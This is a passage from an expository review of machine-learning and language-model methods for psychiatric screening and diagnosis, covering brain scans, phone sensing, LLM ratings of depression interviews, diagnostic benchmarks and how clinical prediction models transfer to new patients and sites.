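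They also tried Llama-3, an LLM from Meta, without training it on any patients. They converted each person's answers into written notes, so that a zero on one sleep question became a sentence about never taking more than 30 minutes to fall asleep. Llama-3 then sorted people into the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 72.6%, about as well as the trained models. In a separate sample of 590 people with mood disorders, its balanced accuracy fell to 61.2%. The notes for that sample contained less information, so the drop may not be due entirely to the change of patients. Real clinical notes would also be less complete and orderly than ones generated from a questionnaire.

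### Larger imaging studies

This study's sample of 124 was small, so a bigger one might find a signal in brain structure that it missed. For depression, though, the largest studies have found very little. *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* (Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2025) used scans from 2,772 people with depression and 4,240 healthy volunteers at 31 sites. The team measured the thickness, curvature and depth of the brain's folds at many points across its surface, rather than averaging over whole regions. They then trained a simple classifier and a deep neural network originally designed for images.

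The simple classifier had a balanced accuracy of 53% on sites left out of training, and the neural network had 51%. When training and test data came from the same sites, these figures rose to 55% and 58%, an increase the researchers attribute to differences between sites. Finer measurements and a more flexible model made no useful difference. The task looks easier than that of Mikolas and colleagues, since it only involved distinguishing people with a diagnosis from healthy volunteers.

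Scans of brain activity do somewhat better. Functional MRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and researchers calculate how closely activity in each pair of regions rises and falls together. Su, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Site Transfer Classification of Major Depressive Disorder*, trained a neural network on these measurements in 3,335 people from 33 sites, about half of them with depression. It classified 62% of people correctly at sites left out of training.

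Their paper's summary gives a higher figure, 70%, which depends on two further steps. The researchers first adjusted the network using some of the people from the new site and tested it on the others, which raised accuracy to 67%. A hospital could do the same, but it would first have to scan and diagnose some of its own patients. The researchers then chose, for each site, the length of training that gave the highest accuracy, which produced the rest of the gain. A hospital could not know the best length in advance, so 67% is the fairer figure.

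Su and colleagues also used their method to tell men from women in scans of healthy people, and it was right 87% of the time. The network can therefore detect a strong difference between groups from these scans. Depression seems to produce much weaker or more varied differences, which makes sense because the diagnosis covers so many combinations of symptoms.

Reported accuracy is higher for psychosis. *Machine learning-based morphological brain analysis in schizophrenia and unaffected siblings* reports that AUCs for detecting schizophrenia from brain structure now often exceed 0.85, and that models predict which high-risk people will develop psychosis within one to two years with about 70% to 85% accuracy. Mikolas and colleagues cite a study of people at high risk of psychosis in which scans alone predicted later functioning with a balanced accuracy of up to 76%. Some advantage is plausible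 because schizophrenia involves larger average changes in brain structure than depression. However, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in schizophrenia* notes that these models often do worse on data from elsewhere, and the highest accuracy in the literature, 98.9%, is well above what one would expect given how often psychiatrists agree on the diagnosis.

### Phones and wearables

A scan captures the brain during one visit, but a phone can collect data all day for years. Collecting data on behaviour or body signals without asking the person anything is called passive sensing. Software groups the phone's location coordinates into places, such as home, a gym or a friend's dormitory, and adds up the time spent at each. It also converts motion sensor readings into minutes of walking, running or keeping still. Other features include how often the person unlocks the screen, estimated bedtimes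 and waking times, and how often the microphone picks up sound at home. Depression often disturbs sleep and leads people to withdraw from others, so changes in these features might accompany an episode or come shortly before it.

The College Experience dataset is the longest-running public collection of this kind on students' mental health. It covers 215 students at Dartmouth College in the United States between 2017 and 2022. Each week, the students received the PHQ-4, a four-question form on anxiety and depression scored from 0 to 12. In *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the dataset to compare three families of models. Each model used a week of phone data, condensed from 172 raw measurements to at most 35 features a day, to predict whether the student's PHQ-4 result a week later would be normal, mild, moderate or severe.

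The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the four levels so that each counts equally. Equal weighting matters because 62% of the results were normal and only 4% were severe. The best model, with a score of 0.58, was a Transformer, a neural network that learns which days in a sequence to give most weight. Logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, scored 0.50, and the LLMs scored about 0.44. Answering "normal" every time would score 0.18. In plain accuracy, the Transformer's lead over always answering "normal" was modest, at 64% against 55%.

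The Transformer did worst on moderate symptoms, where only 30% of its forecasts were right. It found 49% of the severe cases, and 92% of its severe forecasts were right. That is impressive given how rare severe symptoms were, but the test used later weeks of data from the same 215 students. All the models also did best when their data included a code identifying the student, so some of the success may come from linking students to their earlier severe symptoms. The test did not measure how well the Transformer would forecast for new students.

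Feng and colleagues gave the LLMs the phone data as a text table. Without examples, two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3 classed every student as normal, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classed almost everyone as mild. The LLMs did much better when the request included a few earlier records with their PHQ-4 results, and they worked best with weekly averages of five broad categories, such as sleep and social time. A larger version of Qwen3 did no better than a small one. Much stronger LLMs have appeared since and may handle long tables of numbers better, but this study gives no reason to prefer an LLM to a model designed for such data.

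Wearables add signals from the body. The most common in Caragață and colleagues' review is heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which reflects how the nervous system responds to stress and rest. Other devices record electrical activity from the brain, through electrodes on the scalp, or from muscles, including those of the face. A computer filters out interference from movement, then calculates features such as the strength of each frequency or how irregular the signal is. The reviewers report accuracies of 78% to 94% in controlled settings, but they class 89% of the studies as proofs of concept. Exercise, caffeine and illness also change heart rate, and researchers can control these in a laboratory but not in daily life.

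### Speech and social media posts

Clinicians have long noticed that some people with depression speak slowly, quietly and with little variation in pitch. To measure this, software cuts a recording into overlapping slices, each a few hundredths of a second long. It calculates the pitch, loudness and mix of frequencies in each slice, then summarises them over the whole recording, for example as the average pitch and how much it varies. Pause length and words per minute are further features. Newer systems pass the sound through a neural network already trained on many hours of other people's speech, and use the numbers it produces as features. These can capture patterns that a fixed list of features would miss, but it is hard to tell what any one number represents, and it may reflect the microphone, the room or a sore throat.

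Software can analyse a person's words separately from their voice. It can count certain words, such as "I" or "tired", or convert whole sentences into numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A person may describe a bad month in a cheerful tone, so their words and voice can suggest different conclusions. The words may also reveal what the interviewer asked, as the DAIC-WOZ results showed.

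People write social media posts without an interviewer present or a researcher in mind, but it is hard to label which of them have depression. Researchers rarely have a clinical interview for each account, so they often count people as depressed if they mention a diagnosis or post in a support forum. A model trained this way may learn to recognise people who talk about depression and miss those who have it but never mention it. Feng and colleagues cite early tests in which ChatGPT, then using GPT-3.5, scored 5% to 10% below specialised models at detecting stress, depression and suicide risk. GPT-3.5 is an old LLM, but a better one would still be affected by any faults in the labels.

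### Comparing the inputs

The inputs differ widely in the work they involve and the privacy they cost.

| Input | Burden | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Health records | None for the patient, but the clinic needs good digital records | Covers years of confidential notes, which patients wrote none of and may never have read |
| Questionnaires and interviews | From a few minutes to two hours | Limited to what the person agrees to answer |
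| Brain scans | A hospital visit, an expensive machine and trained staff | Shows little about daily life |
| Phones and wearables | Little effort, but the person must keep the device charged and the app running for months | Tracks movements, sleep and habits day and night |
| Speech | A short recording or a full interview | Captures an identifiable voice and whatever the person talks about |
| Social media posts | None | Uses posts written for other readers, sometimes without the writer's knowledge |

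On present evidence, questionnaires are the most worthwhile input for the effort they take, and structural brain scans for depression are the least. The comparison between these two is fairly reliable because Mikolas and colleagues tested both on the same 124 people, with the same outcome and the same sites left out. No study has compared all six inputs in this way.

Ranking them by their published figures would be misleading because the figures come from different tasks. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues separated patients from healthy volunteers, whereas Hansen and colleagues had to identify a small minority within a group of psychiatric patients. Some researchers tested their models at new hospitals, but Feng and colleagues tested their model on students whose data it had been trained on. The measures also differ. An AUC of 0.58 is close to guessing, while a macro-F1 of 0.58 on Feng and colleagues'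 task is far above the 0.18 for always answering "normal".

Comparing models on the same measure can still be misleading when their thresholds differ. Hansen and colleagues' Danish schizophrenia model had a sensitivity of 19.4% and a specificity of 96.3%, which average to a balanced accuracy of 58%, almost the same as the 57.1% from the best scan measurements in the German study. But the Danish model ranks patients well, with an AUC of 0.80, and its balanced accuracy is low because the researchers chose to flag only 4% of predictions. Flagging more would raise its balanced accuracy considerably but also cause many more false alarms.

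## Language models that rate interviews and suggest diagnoses

In the German study of young adults, Llama-3 was given only tidy written notes and predicted impairment about as well as models trained on patient data. Other researchers give LLMs whole interview transcripts and ask how depressed the speaker is, or which disorder the patient has. Researchers can set up such a request in many reasonable ways, and their choice can lead to very different ratings of the same person.

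### How an LLM becomes a rater

In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) tested how much the set-up matters by building 880 raters and applying them all to the same 189 interviews. Each rater was a different combination of five ordinary choices.

Lin used 11 open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. They included versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. The licence for the interviews required Lin to process them locally, which ruled out models such as GPT-5 that run only on a company's servers.

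Lin worded the request to the model in five ways. The first told it to fill in the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire on the participant's behalf. The second told it to rate the participant as an experienced psychiatrist would. The third was stricter and told it to count only symptoms the participant had explicitly reported and treat the rest as absent. The fourth told it to answer as if it were the participant, and the fifth told it to use every available cue, including what the person avoided talking about.

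The model can read either the participant's words alone or the whole conversation. It can rate each symptom with a digit from 0 to 3, with a letter from A ("not at all") to D ("nearly every day"), or with the same letters in reverse order. It can also give a total score from 0 to 24 without rating each symptom.

The last choice is how to turn the answer into a score. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible answer. Suppose it gives one symptom a 40% chance of a score of 0, 30% of 1, 20% of 2 and 10% of 3. One scoring rule takes the most likely score, which is 0. The other takes the average weighted by probability, which is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3, or 1. If all eight symptoms had these probabilities, the person would score 0 under the first rule and 8 under the second, just short of the usual threshold of 10.

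### Disagreement about the same people

The interviews were the DAIC-WOZ recordings with the animated interviewer Ellie. The reference standard was each participant's PHQ-8 score, and 57 of the 189 (30%) scored 10 or more. Lin published the analysis plan and finalised the code before comparing any ratings with these scores.

Among the 330 raters that combined symptom ratings using the weighted average, Lin found that stable differences between participants explained 10.5% of the variation in scores, while the choice of model explained 30.0%. If ratings depended only on the participant, differences between participants would explain all of the variation. Some of the rest came from models that rated particular people unusually high or low. Even if all such effects count as information about the participant, the participant's share rises only to 31%.

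Many of the raters ranked people fairly well. The median AUC was 0.75, and 540 of the 880 reached at least 0.70. But two raters drawn at random from those 540 disagreed 40% of the time about whether to flag a person. The raters were not unanimous about any participant, and half of them flagged one whose PHQ-8 score was only 5.

Some of these raters may be ones nobody would use, so Lin picked out 44 with conventional settings, such as digits and plain wording, without looking at their performance. These still disagreed 31% of the time. Disagreement fell to 12% among the 75 raters whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70. But a clinic would need its own labelled patients to identify those 75, and much of the appeal of an LLM is that it can be used without them.

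Telling the models to count only explicitly reported symptoms lowered the share of people flagged by a median of 27 percentage points, as expected from a stricter instruction. Reversing the answer letters also changed the share flagged, by a median of 21 points and in one case by 85, even though the interview and the symptoms stayed the same. Digits worked best as an answer format, with a median AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for letters and 0.66 for reversed letters.

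Technical changes that a clinic might not know about had similar effects. When Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B in a compressed form with different software, a median of 21% of its decisions changed. A software update during a patient's care could therefore change their score even if their symptoms stayed the same.

Checking whether a rater's symptom ratings are consistent with each other doesn't show whether they are accurate. Most raters were consistent across the eight symptoms, but the most consistent were no more accurate than the others. A model's ratings can be consistent because the same mistaken overall assessment of a person affects all of them.

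### Two raters with the same AUC

Lin gives an example of two models, each in a typical configuration, that rank people almost equally well. The table shows the results they would give for 100 people like those in the study, 30 of whom score 10 or more on the PHQ-8.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Correctly flagged | 16 | 29 |
| Wrongly flagged | 8 | 51 |
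| Positive screens missed | 14 | 1 |

Qwen misses nearly half the people it should flag. Mistral misses almost none, but nearly two-thirds of the people it flags are false positives. Their AUCs would give a clinic no reason to prefer either model, yet the clinic would have 24 people to assess with Qwen and 80 with Mistral.

The difference comes from each rater's offset, which is how far its scores are, on average, above or below the participants' own. Mistral's scores are higher, so more people reach 10. Across all the raters, the offset accounted for 91% of the variation in how many people they flagged. For raters near the middle of the range, each extra point of offset added about 13 flagged people per 100. The AUC does not reflect the offset because it depends only on ranking.

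### Resetting the threshold with 40 patients

A clinic with some labelled patients can easily correct an offset. Lin took 40 participants at random and used their PHQ-8 scores to keep only raters with an AUC of at least 0.70. Lin then set each remaining rater's threshold so that it flagged about as many of the 40 as the questionnaire did. Lin tested the adjusted raters on the other participants and repeated the procedure with 200 random splits.

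Average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters halved from 40% to 20%. This is a real improvement, but from a poor starting point, since a rater that flagged nobody would have been right about 70% of these people.

Two raters still made opposite decisions about one person in five because a new threshold changes how many people a rater flags but not how it ranks them. Lin showed this by having every rater flag its 57 highest scorers, as if a service had only 57 appointments. For two raters with good AUCs, about 17 people on each list were missing from the other. Using 80 labelled participants instead of 40 left the disagreement at 20%.

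Other ways of setting the threshold involved a trade-off. One method cut disagreement to 16% but found only 42% of the people with positive screens. Another, which aimed to find at least 80% of them, found 78% but raised disagreement to 27%. Lin also tried leaving a person undecided unless at least 80% of the raters agreed. The majority was then correct for 86% of the remaining people, but nearly half of the people with positive screens were left undecided, so a clinician would still have to assess them.

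Lin repeated the study on 86 new interviews from the same laboratory, in which Ellie was fully automatic and software produced the transcripts. Raters with good AUCs again disagreed 40% of the time. The choice of model explained 26.2% of the variation, and stable differences between participants explained 13.0%. Recalibrating with 40 labelled participants again raised accuracy to 75%, this time from 59%, after which the raters disagreed 21% of the time. However, Lin added the recalibration tests after analysing these new interviews, so those tests did not check a prediction made in advance.

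Not all the corrections worked out on the first set of interviews worked well on the second, where 34% of people screened positive. The thresholds based on the share of positive screens did reasonably well, flagging 37% of people. Subtracting each rater's offset from the first set overcorrected, flagging only 23%. A clinic that uses another clinic's correction should check it on some of its own patients.

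The largest model Lin tested, gpt-oss-20b, is small compared with the leading LLMs, and all the models had to answer without reasoning first. Larger models in the study ranked people better but were no better calibrated. The strongest current models might disagree less, but Lin didn't test them. No psychiatrists read the transcripts either, so we don't know whether they would have agreed more than the LLMs did. The reference standard was a self-report questionnaire rather than a diagnosis, which affects the accuracy figures but not how often the raters disagreed with one another.

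### Where LLM ratings hold up

Larger models have done well in other studies. Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, tested 11 LLMs on recorded interviews with 1,437 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks. The models estimated each person's score on a self-report checklist for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Two experts did the same for 187 of the interviews. The experts' estimates correlated with the checklist scores at 0.44, compared with 0.53 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.59 for GPT-5.

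The experts agreed closely with each other, so their lower result was not due to carelessness. They may have judged severity differently from the patients, and the study cannot establish who was right. But GPT-5's estimates did add information to the checklist. Among people with the same checklist score, those whom GPT-5 rated higher tended to have slightly worse symptoms about a year later (a partial correlation of 0.13).

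Kaliosis and colleagues also found that the level of the scores was easier to correct than their order. Adjusting Llama's scores to a more realistic spread cut their average error from 10.95 points to 8.25, but their correlation with the checklist rose only from 0.426 to 0.434. *ADAPTS* (2026) likewise describes LLM ratings of depression and anxiety interviews that keep the relative order of severity but are off by a consistent amount.

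An LLM's agreement with trained raters depends partly on the type of interview. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) compared LLM and clinical ratings of people at risk of schizophrenia, using the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. The correlation was 0.73 for structured interviews, about the same as the 0.70 an older study had found between human raters. For open-ended interviews it fell to 0.42, and the LLM rated patients as much less ill than they were. An open-ended interview may not cover some symptoms, and an LLM that only reads the transcript can't ask about them. *Reading between the Lines* (2026) reports good results from interviews in which clinicians took a patient's history. In most set-ups, open models' ratings of depression differed from the experts' by less than one point on average.

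LLMs may be better suited to following one person over time than to screening, because consistently rating someone too high or too low does not affect whether their score rises or falls. In *Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries*, 108 adults recorded short video diaries for two to three weeks and rated their own depression each day. LLM ratings of the transcripts rose and fell with each person's own ratings, at a correlation of 0.45 across days. Averaged over the whole period, the LLM ratings correlated at 0.61 with the self-ratings and 0.53 with symptom severity in a clinical interview. This is encouraging for long-term monitoring, where people tire of answering the same questions, because many of the participants were in treatment and the diaries did not involve filling in a form.

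LLMs can also check human raters instead of replacing them. *The MADRS Pipeline* (2026) describes a system for drug trials in which clinicians score depression on a standard scale. An LLM also scores each item from the interview transcript, and the system flags items where the clinician may not have followed the scale's rules. If the LLM makes a mistake, the main effect is that someone rechecks a score unnecessarily.

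### Choosing among disorders

Naming a disorder is harder than rating severity, because many disorders share symptoms. *MentalBench* (2026) tests diagnosis with 24,750 invented cases covering 23 disorders. The researchers worked with a psychiatrist to turn the DSM-5 into a network of symptoms, minimum durations and rules for telling similar disorders apart. They used the network to decide the facts of each case, and three LLMs wrote the cases up. The models being tested chose from four diagnoses.

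There are four types of case. Some are complete professional summaries, and others are a patient's own patchy account. In a third type the symptoms fit two disorders equally well, so the right answer is to name both. The remaining cases include a detail that rules one of the two out. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Complete summary | Patient's account | Two disorders fit | One ruled out |
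|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 91% | 15% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 90% | 22% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 88% | 35% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94% | 83% | 53% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, 62.69%. All four models nearly always recognised a disorder from a complete description, so they have learned the criteria. They made mistakes when symptoms overlapped. For example, someone who is depressed and hears voices might have major depression or schizoaffective disorder. To tell them apart, a clinician has to find out whether the voices continue for at least two weeks when the person's mood is normal. If the account doesn't mention this, both diagnoses remain possible, but the closed models, such as Claude and GPT, usually named just one. Open models such as Qwen tended to name both even when the account had ruled one out.

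All the models tested did well on cases with a single correct diagnosis when the prompt said that only one was correct. They could pick the best diagnosis but were bad at judging how many the evidence supported, and that number isn't given in advance for a real patient.

Invented cases are neater than real ones. In *MentalSeek-Dx*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) built MentalDx Bench from 712 real hospital records. Psychiatrists labelled each record with one of 76 disorders, grouped into 16 broad categories. Qwen3-Max chose the right category for 83.15% of the records but the right disorder for only 52.67%. GPT-5.1 scored 81% on categories and 54% on disorders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81% and 60%, the best disorder score of the 18 existing models tested.

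A model can get the broad category right but the part that matters for treatment wrong. For example, it may recognise a mood disorder but confuse bipolar disorder with depression. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 88% on obsessive-compulsive and related disorders but 40% on mood disorders. Twelve psychiatrists examined 360 wrong answers from the 18 models. The most common errors were drawing the wrong conclusion from the symptoms (25%), failing to identify the condition (22%) and overlooking a symptom (21%). Sun and colleagues argue that the models connect familiar symptoms directly to a diagnosis, when they should consider several diagnoses and rule them out one by one.

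Medical training did not reliably help. ClinicalGPT-R1 chose the right category 36% of the time, compared with 47% for Qwen2.5-7B, the general model it was built from. Sun and colleagues trained a fairly small model to list possible disorders and compare them step by step, and it beat all 18 others. They excluded records with more than one disorder or an unclear conclusion, so their test leaves out some of the hardest patients.

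Psychiatrists also agree more often on the broad category than on the exact disorder, but the drop is smaller. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026), two psychiatrists read 1,048 records from a Romanian hospital. When both thought a record contained enough information, they chose the same broad category 89.5% of the time and the same detailed code 79.9% of the time.

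Presacan and colleagues mainly tested whether LLMs detect when information is missing. They showed each record to nine models in up to five parts, starting with the symptoms at admission, and the psychiatrists marked when a diagnosis became reasonable. Given only the first part and no advice to be careful, GPT-5.4 requested more information in about a quarter of the cases that needed it, and Claude Opus 4.6 in just over half. Diagnoses made too early were less accurate.

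Even when told that they could decline to diagnose, most models given the whole record still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients for whom the psychiatrists thought the information insufficient. Mistral 3.1 24B declined more often, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose records were sufficient. The figures for insufficient records are less certain because there were few of them.

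An LLM may overlook a disorder even when it has noted the symptoms. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes discounted symptoms of anxiety or PTSD they had noted when the person was coping well.

### When the LLM asks the questions

An LLM that conducts the interview can ask for missing information if it identifies what is missing. *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 345 simulated patients, each played by an LLM that revealed a symptom only if the interviewer asked about it. The patients' details came from complete MentalBench cases. Leading models had solved cases of this type about 94% of the time when given all the information at once.

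The interviewers were newer models, but they scored lower. Claude Sonnet 5 reached the right diagnosis in 76% to 77% of interviews, depending on which LLM played the patient. GPT-5.4 scored 70% to 74%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 71% to 74%. The older Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B scored between 41% and 51%. MentalBench offers only four possible answers, which probably explains part of the drop from 94%.

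After each reply, the interviewer had to list the disorders it was still considering. When GPT-5.6 Terra played the patient, the three newer models' lists left out 35% to 41% of the disorders that the patient's answers had not yet ruled out. In 30% of its interviews, Llama collected enough evidence to support its diagnosis, but the diagnosis was wrong.

In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) divided interviewing and diagnosis between two copies of GPT-5.6 Terra. One interviews the patient, keeps private notes on what is still unclear and can look up diagnostic criteria. The other reads the transcript, sets out the evidence for and against each possible disorder, and suggests up to three diagnoses or none. On 81 simulated patients not used in development, the system's first suggestion was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 51.9%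 for the same model given a simple prompt.

The researchers also used an LLM to interview 101 adult volunteers in Iran, and two psychologists read the transcripts. The psychologists thought 58 of the transcripts did not support a diagnosis. With the simple request, GPT-5.6 Terra still suggested one for 31 of those 58, while the more careful system did so for 19. When the psychologists did make a diagnosis, the two approaches were about equally good at including it in their suggestions. But the psychologists saw only what the LLM had asked about, so if it never asked about past mania, for example, they and the systems could have missed the same disorder.

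The most thorough test with human experts is in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026), which trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on simulated first appointments. An LLM played patients who revealed important facts only if the interviewer earned their trust and asked the right questions. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded each conversation for diagnosis, communication and safety, and training made Flash-Lite more likely to produce the kinds of conversation that were graded highly.

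The researchers then had 32 psychiatrists act as patients in text conversations with the model before and after training, without telling them which version was which. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the transcripts and scored the trained version higher in 77% of 60 matched pairs. They rated its list of possible diagnoses as appropriate in 68% of conversations, up from 33% before training. Conversations with the trained version also included far more questions and lasted a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 before training, but the gains were not clearly larger in the pairs that differed most in length.

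The trained model still recommended complete and appropriate treatment in only 47% of these conversations. In a separate set of 127 simulated appointments, it left out at least one essential question 61% of the time, down from 97% before training. The researchers also designed 256 simulated patients to provoke dangerous mistakes, for instance by hiding a crisis behind a minor complaint. The model failed to recommend sufficiently urgent care for 12.9% of them, down from 30.5% before training. A filter that checks the model's replies would miss many of these failures, because the harm comes from questions the model left out.

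The study also gives a reason to be careful with results from simulated patients, including those of Shin and colleagues. When Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the conversations from 0 to 1, training raised the grade by 0.34 if an LLM played the patient, but by only 0.21 if a psychiatrist did. Even the psychiatrists may have been easier to interview than real patients, since they know which symptoms matter and how to describe them. Schmidgall and colleagues did not have human clinicians conduct the same interviews, so their results don't show how the model compares with a psychiatrist.

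## What happens when a model meets new patients in new places

Researchers usually test a model on people much like those whose data trained it. A hospital that adopts the model will use it on its own patients, who may be older or more severely ill, and whose doctors may treat them differently. Such differences between training data and later data are called distribution shift. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that we should expect these differences, because patients vary from place to place, clinics measure things differently, and both change over time. One successful test elsewhere therefore doesn't show that a model will work in the next clinic. How much a shift worsens the model's predictions, and whether the clinic can correct this, depends on what has changed.

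### Three ways the data can change

Statisticians write x for a person's features and y for the outcome. When only P(x), the distribution of features, changes, the mix of people is different, but a person with given features is as likely to be ill as before. Suppose a team trains a depression model on adults under 65 and a clinic uses it on people in their eighties. The model has to apply the pattern it found in younger adults, which may be wrong at that age. A change in P(x) can also make the model rank people less accurately, even if every predicted risk is right. In a general clinic, some people are well and others very ill, so they are fairly easy to rank. On a ward where everyone is severely ill, the same model has to rank people who differ much less, and its AUC falls.

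A change in P(y) means that the outcome is more or less common. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) analysed drug trials in which 47% of adults in a first episode of schizophrenia were in remission after four weeks, but only 24% of older adults were. The odds of remission (the chance of remission divided by the chance of no remission) were 0.90 in the first group and 0.32 in the second, so the older adults' odds were about 0.36 times as high. If patients who recover otherwise look the same in both trials, a researcher can adapt a model trained on the first-episode patients for the older adults by multiplying everyone's predicted odds by 0.36. A patient whom the model gave a 50% chance of remission, which is odds of 1, would then have odds of 0.36, or a 26% chance.

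When P(y|x) changes, the same signs carry a different risk. Suppose one region has plenty of psychiatric beds, so doctors there admit people with moderate depression. Another region has few beds, so doctors admit only people in immediate danger. A past admission is then a much stronger sign of suicide risk in the second region, and a model trained in the first would give it too little weight when used in the second.

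Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted risks without changing how it weighs the features. The usual method works on the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

To recalibrate the model, a clinic scores some of its own patients, finds out what happened to them, and has a computer find the best-fitting values of a and b. Changing a raises or lowers everyone's risk, which corrects for a change in how common the outcome is. Changing b widens or narrows the differences between patients, which helps if all the signs have become stronger or weaker to the same degree. But as long as b is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. Recalibration can't fix the model in the psychiatric beds example, because one feature has the wrong weight and some patients are in the wrong order.

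*Transdiagnostic Risk Calculator for the Automatic Detection of Individuals at Risk* describes how a tool that estimates psychosis risk from health records performed at a second English mental health trust, which had different services and a different mix of patients. The best-fitting calibration slope, b, was 0.75, meaning that patients' actual risks differed less than the tool predicted. Updating the tool corrected this by bringing b to 1, but it didn't improve how well the tool ranked patients by risk, as measured by the C-index, which was 0.73 both before and after.

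### Five trials of antipsychotic drugs

Chekroud and colleagues tested how well a model carries over between very similar studies. They used five antipsychotic trials funded by the drug company Janssen. Every patient had a diagnosis of schizophrenia and was randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo, and every trial measured symptoms on the same scale after four weeks. One trial enrolled adults in a first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic schizophrenia, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. Of 1,962 patients at 194 sites on four continents, 1,513 had the symptom scores needed for the analysis.

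The model used information collected before treatment to predict whether a patient would be in remission at four weeks. It could use 217 predictors, including age, past hospital stays, individual symptoms, and blood and urine tests. Some predictors combined the treatment with another fact about the patient, so the model could learn, for instance, that a drug helped younger people more.

With so many predictors and as few as 99 patients in a trial, overfitting was a serious risk. The researchers therefore used elastic net, a form of regression with two penalties on the weights. The LASSO penalty drops uninformative predictors, but on its own it tends to keep only one of a group of predictors that carry similar information. The second penalty, which grows with the square of each weight, spreads the weight across the group. The researchers tried 400 combinations of penalty settings and kept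 the one that did best in ten-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times with different random splits.

They then measured the models' balanced accuracy in four ways:

| Patients used for the test | Average | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients who trained the model | 72% | 66–77% | 5 of 5 |
| Held-back patients from the same trial (cross-validation) | 60% | 56–67% | 3 of 5 |
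| Patients from one other trial | 54% | 48–61% | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 54% | 50–58% | 2 of 5 |

The biggest drop, from 72% to 60%, came from overfitting and occurred within a single trial. Even the 60% may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the penalty settings that did best on the same folds. The figure fell another six points when the models were tested on a different trial, which left them with very little predictive power because they were weak to begin with. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, showed the same pattern with even more overfitting. The pattern also held under three other definitions of improvement.

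One of the three explanations Chekroud and colleagues offer is that the patients may differ too much, since the diagnosis covers people at very different stages of illness. In support of this, the three pairs of trials where predictions beat chance all came from the first-episode and chronic trials, not the trials of teenagers or older adults. But this pattern did not hold consistently under other definitions of improvement, and models showed little sign of transferring reliably even between the most similar trials.

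The trials may also have lacked information needed for accurate predictions. They included no data on how each patient's symptoms had changed over time, or on patients' social circumstances, which had helped predict outcomes in earlier research on first-episode psychosis. The researchers see little evidence so far that brain scans or genetic data would improve the predictions.

Outcomes may also depend on the trial itself, for example on how staff recruited patients or what the treatment protocol allowed. Everyone in a trial shares these conditions, so a model trained on that trial alone can't learn how they affect outcomes. But large drug companies standardise their trials, and ordinary clinics probably differ from each other more than these five trials did.

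The last two explanations are hard to tell apart. If stable housing helps people recover and the data don't record who has it, patients with identical records will do better in a country where most people have stable housing. This looks like a change in P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given a patient's record, but the change would disappear if the data included housing.

### A depression model that transferred

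Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) got much better results with the same algorithm in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*. They studied 3,021 people in ten samples, nine from Germany and one from several European sites. The samples included hospital inpatients, outpatients in psychotherapy, and members of the public who said they had been diagnosed with depression.

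The researchers trained an elastic net on 366 inpatients who had taken part in research at a hospital in Münster. With 76 variables, its predictions of depression severity correlated at 0.57 with the actual scores in cross-validation. They then kept only the five most useful variables: neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions), extraversion, general functioning, physical complaints, and emotional abuse in childhood.

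They tested this smaller model, unchanged, on the other nine samples. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with actual severity overall, so they accounted for about 36% of the variation. The correlation ranged from 0.48 in the general public, where only two of the five variables were available, to 0.73 in ordinary inpatients. Those inpatients came from the same hospital as the training patients, though the two groups differed in the course of their illness, medication and personalities.

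Richter and colleagues also express the correlation of 0.60 as an accuracy of 80%. They calculated this figure by adding half the correlation to 50%, not by classifying patients. When they did classify people, by predicting who would be severely depressed both before and after treatment, balanced accuracy at sites left out of training averaged 66% and ranged from 50% to 86%.

Much of the model's success is due to its task, which was to estimate how depressed people were when they gave the other information. Chekroud and colleagues instead tried to predict how people would be after four weeks on a drug or placebo. The effect of treatment may differ between hospitals, but it matters much less when estimating current severity.

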